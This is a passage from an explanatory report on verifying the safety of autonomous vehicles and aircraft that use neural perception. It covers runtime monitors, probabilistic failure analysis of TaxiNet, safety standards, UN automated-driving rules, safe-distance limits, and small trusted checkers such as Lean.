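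This proves the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule, that the controller keeps the aircraft safe if the estimates satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove the first premise, that the camera and network always produce such estimates. Instead, they added a monitor that halts the system as soon as the estimates violate the assumption. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft cannot reach an unsafe state, however bad the network is. They confirmed this with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach.

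The monitor is also small enough for people to examine. In the simplest version it has seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. When the network has 303 possible outputs, the monitor has 301 states and the rest of the system has 92,709. Computing that monitor took about 82 seconds.

The guarantee depends on how well the model matches the real aircraft. The model assumes that each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way. Since the estimates determine the commands, the monitor can then track the true position from a known start using the estimates alone. A real aircraft could slide on ice, and the monitor would not detect it. The proof also assumes that halting is safe, which may not be true on a taxiway that crosses a runway. The probability of a halt approaches 1 the longer the system runs. The system relies on the monitor for safety, but a more accurate network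 makes it more useful because the probability of a halt rises much more slowly.

### How likely the taxiing system is to fail

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculated the risk of failure instead of trying to exclude it. The researchers replaced the camera and the TaxiNet network with a table of probabilities measured on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet's estimate of its heading was correct 67.5% of the time, too far left 30.4% and too far right 2.1%. Of 398 images taken far to the left of the line, TaxiNet placed the aircraft correctly in 101 and on the line in 152.

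The table's size doesn't depend on the network's size, so the calculation is fast. For a run of 30 steps, the model checker took less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway. Accounting for uncertainty in the measured probabilities was much harder. With a limit of two hours, the researchers could calculate confidence intervals only for runs of up to four steps.

The analysis assumes that the test images are independent and representative, and that conditions do not change. It also draws a new error at every step, as did the calculation that gave one failure in ten trillion. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested how much these assumptions matter by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87%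 of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line over two stretches of 20 steps each, assuming at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointed straight ahead.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
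| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the figure for all the images pooled together, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A regulator who saw only this figure would not know that restricting the system to good light removes most of the risk.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for joining stretches when nobody knows their order in advance. Suppose that, from any starting condition in an agreed set, each kind of stretch fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise ends in a condition from the same set. Then the probability of failure over $k$ stretches is at most

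$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and ten stretches, the calculated risk is about 9.6%. The rule does not require the stretches to be independent, because $\varepsilon$ covers the worst permitted start. Within a stretch, however, errors are still drawn afresh at each step, so dirt on the lens or a patch of worn paint could make the real risk higher than calculated.

### What the safety standards require

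Five documents shape how manufacturers argue that learned parts are safe. The first four cover vehicles, and the last, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers aviation.

| Document | Main concern | An example of a problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A broken wire disconnects the camera |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | The detector fails to recognise a person carrying plywood |
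| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training images include too few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle | The argument leaves out fog |
| EASA concept paper (second issue, 2024) | Machine learning in aviation | The training images include no taxiways at night |

ISO 26262 requires the kind of traceability that works for the planner. Engineers analyse each hazard, rate it from A to D by how demanding the safety measures must be, and link every safety requirement to its source, the design and the tests. ISO 21448 covers cases where a system works as designed but still causes harm. It requires engineers to look for conditions that trigger harmful behaviour, including unknown ones, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

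ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It calls for safety requirements on the learned part, control over how teams collect and check data, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole vehicle but does not prescribe a design or a test method. It lists hazards and pitfalls that the case should address, and calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the argument still holds once vehicles are on the road.

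EASA's paper describes "learning assurance", a development process with requirements and checks for the data, the training, the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

None of these documents supplies the missing definition of a pedestrian. They allow for an incomplete definition and call for evidence about what it leaves out. They also do not prohibit a single end-to-end network, but its developer has fewer intermediate results to offer as evidence.

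### How the UN rules treat architecture

A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. That period had not ended by early December, so the regulation was not yet in force.

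The rules apply to systems that do not need constant supervision by a driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show through a safety case that such a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News reports that they must also have an audited safety management system, use credible test methods, monitor and report on the system after launch, and install a device that records safety data. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on these requirements than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation.

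The UN rules for automated vehicles do not favour a particular architecture. An expert quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) calls them technology-neutral, and *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, says that suppliers can support different vehicle architectures. A manufacturer may therefore submit either a modular pipeline or a single end-to-end network, as long as it can show that the system is safe.

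That neutrality is already under discussion. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group consider end-to-end systems specifically. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan accepts that these systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. It is concerned that people can see little of how the systems make decisions, that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes first identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements for end-to-end systems, and only then considering changes to the rules. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through a company's processes for data, training, testing and updates, without special technical tests for each product.

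Pipelines also raise a regulatory problem. The United Kingdom has examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, as they do with lights and tyres. This could avoid repeating the assessment for every car model. But its paper warns that the requirements may be hard to split, that one company may withhold information from another, and that legal responsibility may be unclear. It suggests still validating the system in the vehicle, even if it is approved separately.

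### Limits that work whatever the planner does

Some safety measures don't require engineers to understand the planner at all. A runtime limit checks each output while the system operates and overrides any that break a rule. Keeping a safe distance is a simple case. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ behind another at speed $v_f$, takes time $\rho$ to react and can brake at rate $b$, while the car in front might brake at a higher rate $b_f$. To avoid a collision if the front car brakes to a stop, the gap must be at least

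$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking rates of 5 and 8 metres per second squared, $d = 10 + 40 - 25 = 25$ metres. If a learned planner proposes a path that would shorten the gap to 20 metres, the system rejects it and slows the car. Mobileye published a similar rule in 2017 as part of its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, which also accounts for the rear car accelerating before it reacts.

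Engineers can verify this rule without knowing whether the planner is a pipeline stage or an undivided network. ISO 26262 gives them another reason to use a simple monitor, because it lets them split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. The monitor can then carry the full safety rating, while the complex planner it supervises carries none.

But the rule requires the distance and speed of the vehicle in front. If these values come from the same camera network that gave the planner wrong information, the monitor will fail to catch the resulting mistake. An undivided network may not output them at all, which is why Gao and colleagues could not add their braking rule to one of the systems they tested. A separate radar could supply both values, but this would require building a second, smaller perception stage.

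When a limit rejects an output, the system also needs a safe fallback action. Braking is usually acceptable behind another car, but not if the vehicle would stop on a level crossing. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

Other runtime checks use the network's internal activity and are less general. In their probabilistic study, Păsăreanu and colleagues found patterns of activity in TaxiNet's last layers that tended to accompany large errors. Their guard rejects any image that produces such a pattern and takes another, and it stops the aircraft after a set number of consecutive rejections. It rejected 17.9% of the test images. Heading accuracy was 76% on the remaining images, compared with 70% on the full set.

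The calculation again treats each new image as an independent trial, so three rejections in a row have a probability of $0.179^3$, or about 0.6%. If glare caused the first rejection, the next two would be much more likely, and the aircraft would stop more often than predicted. Engineers would have to find the patterns again after retraining the network, but the distance rule would stay the same.

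### Small checkers for large systems

A large, untrusted system can produce an answer together with evidence for it, and a trusted checker, a small program that people have examined closely, then decides whether the evidence is valid. This works when checking the evidence is much simpler than finding the answer. For example, anyone can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them, however the factors were found.

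On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People could verify the proof without reading every line or understanding how Claude works, but they had to trust Lean's small core program and confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

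Checking that a car drives safely differs from checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean in two ways. First, "drive safely" has no definition as complete as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers can formalise parts of it, such as the safe following distance, but not how to treat a child who might run after a ball. Second, a driving checker depends on sensors to describe the world, while Lean can check a proof without any outside information. A program can prove that a planned path stays at least a metre from every object on a list, but if the detector has left a pedestrian off the list, the program can still approve a path that hits them.
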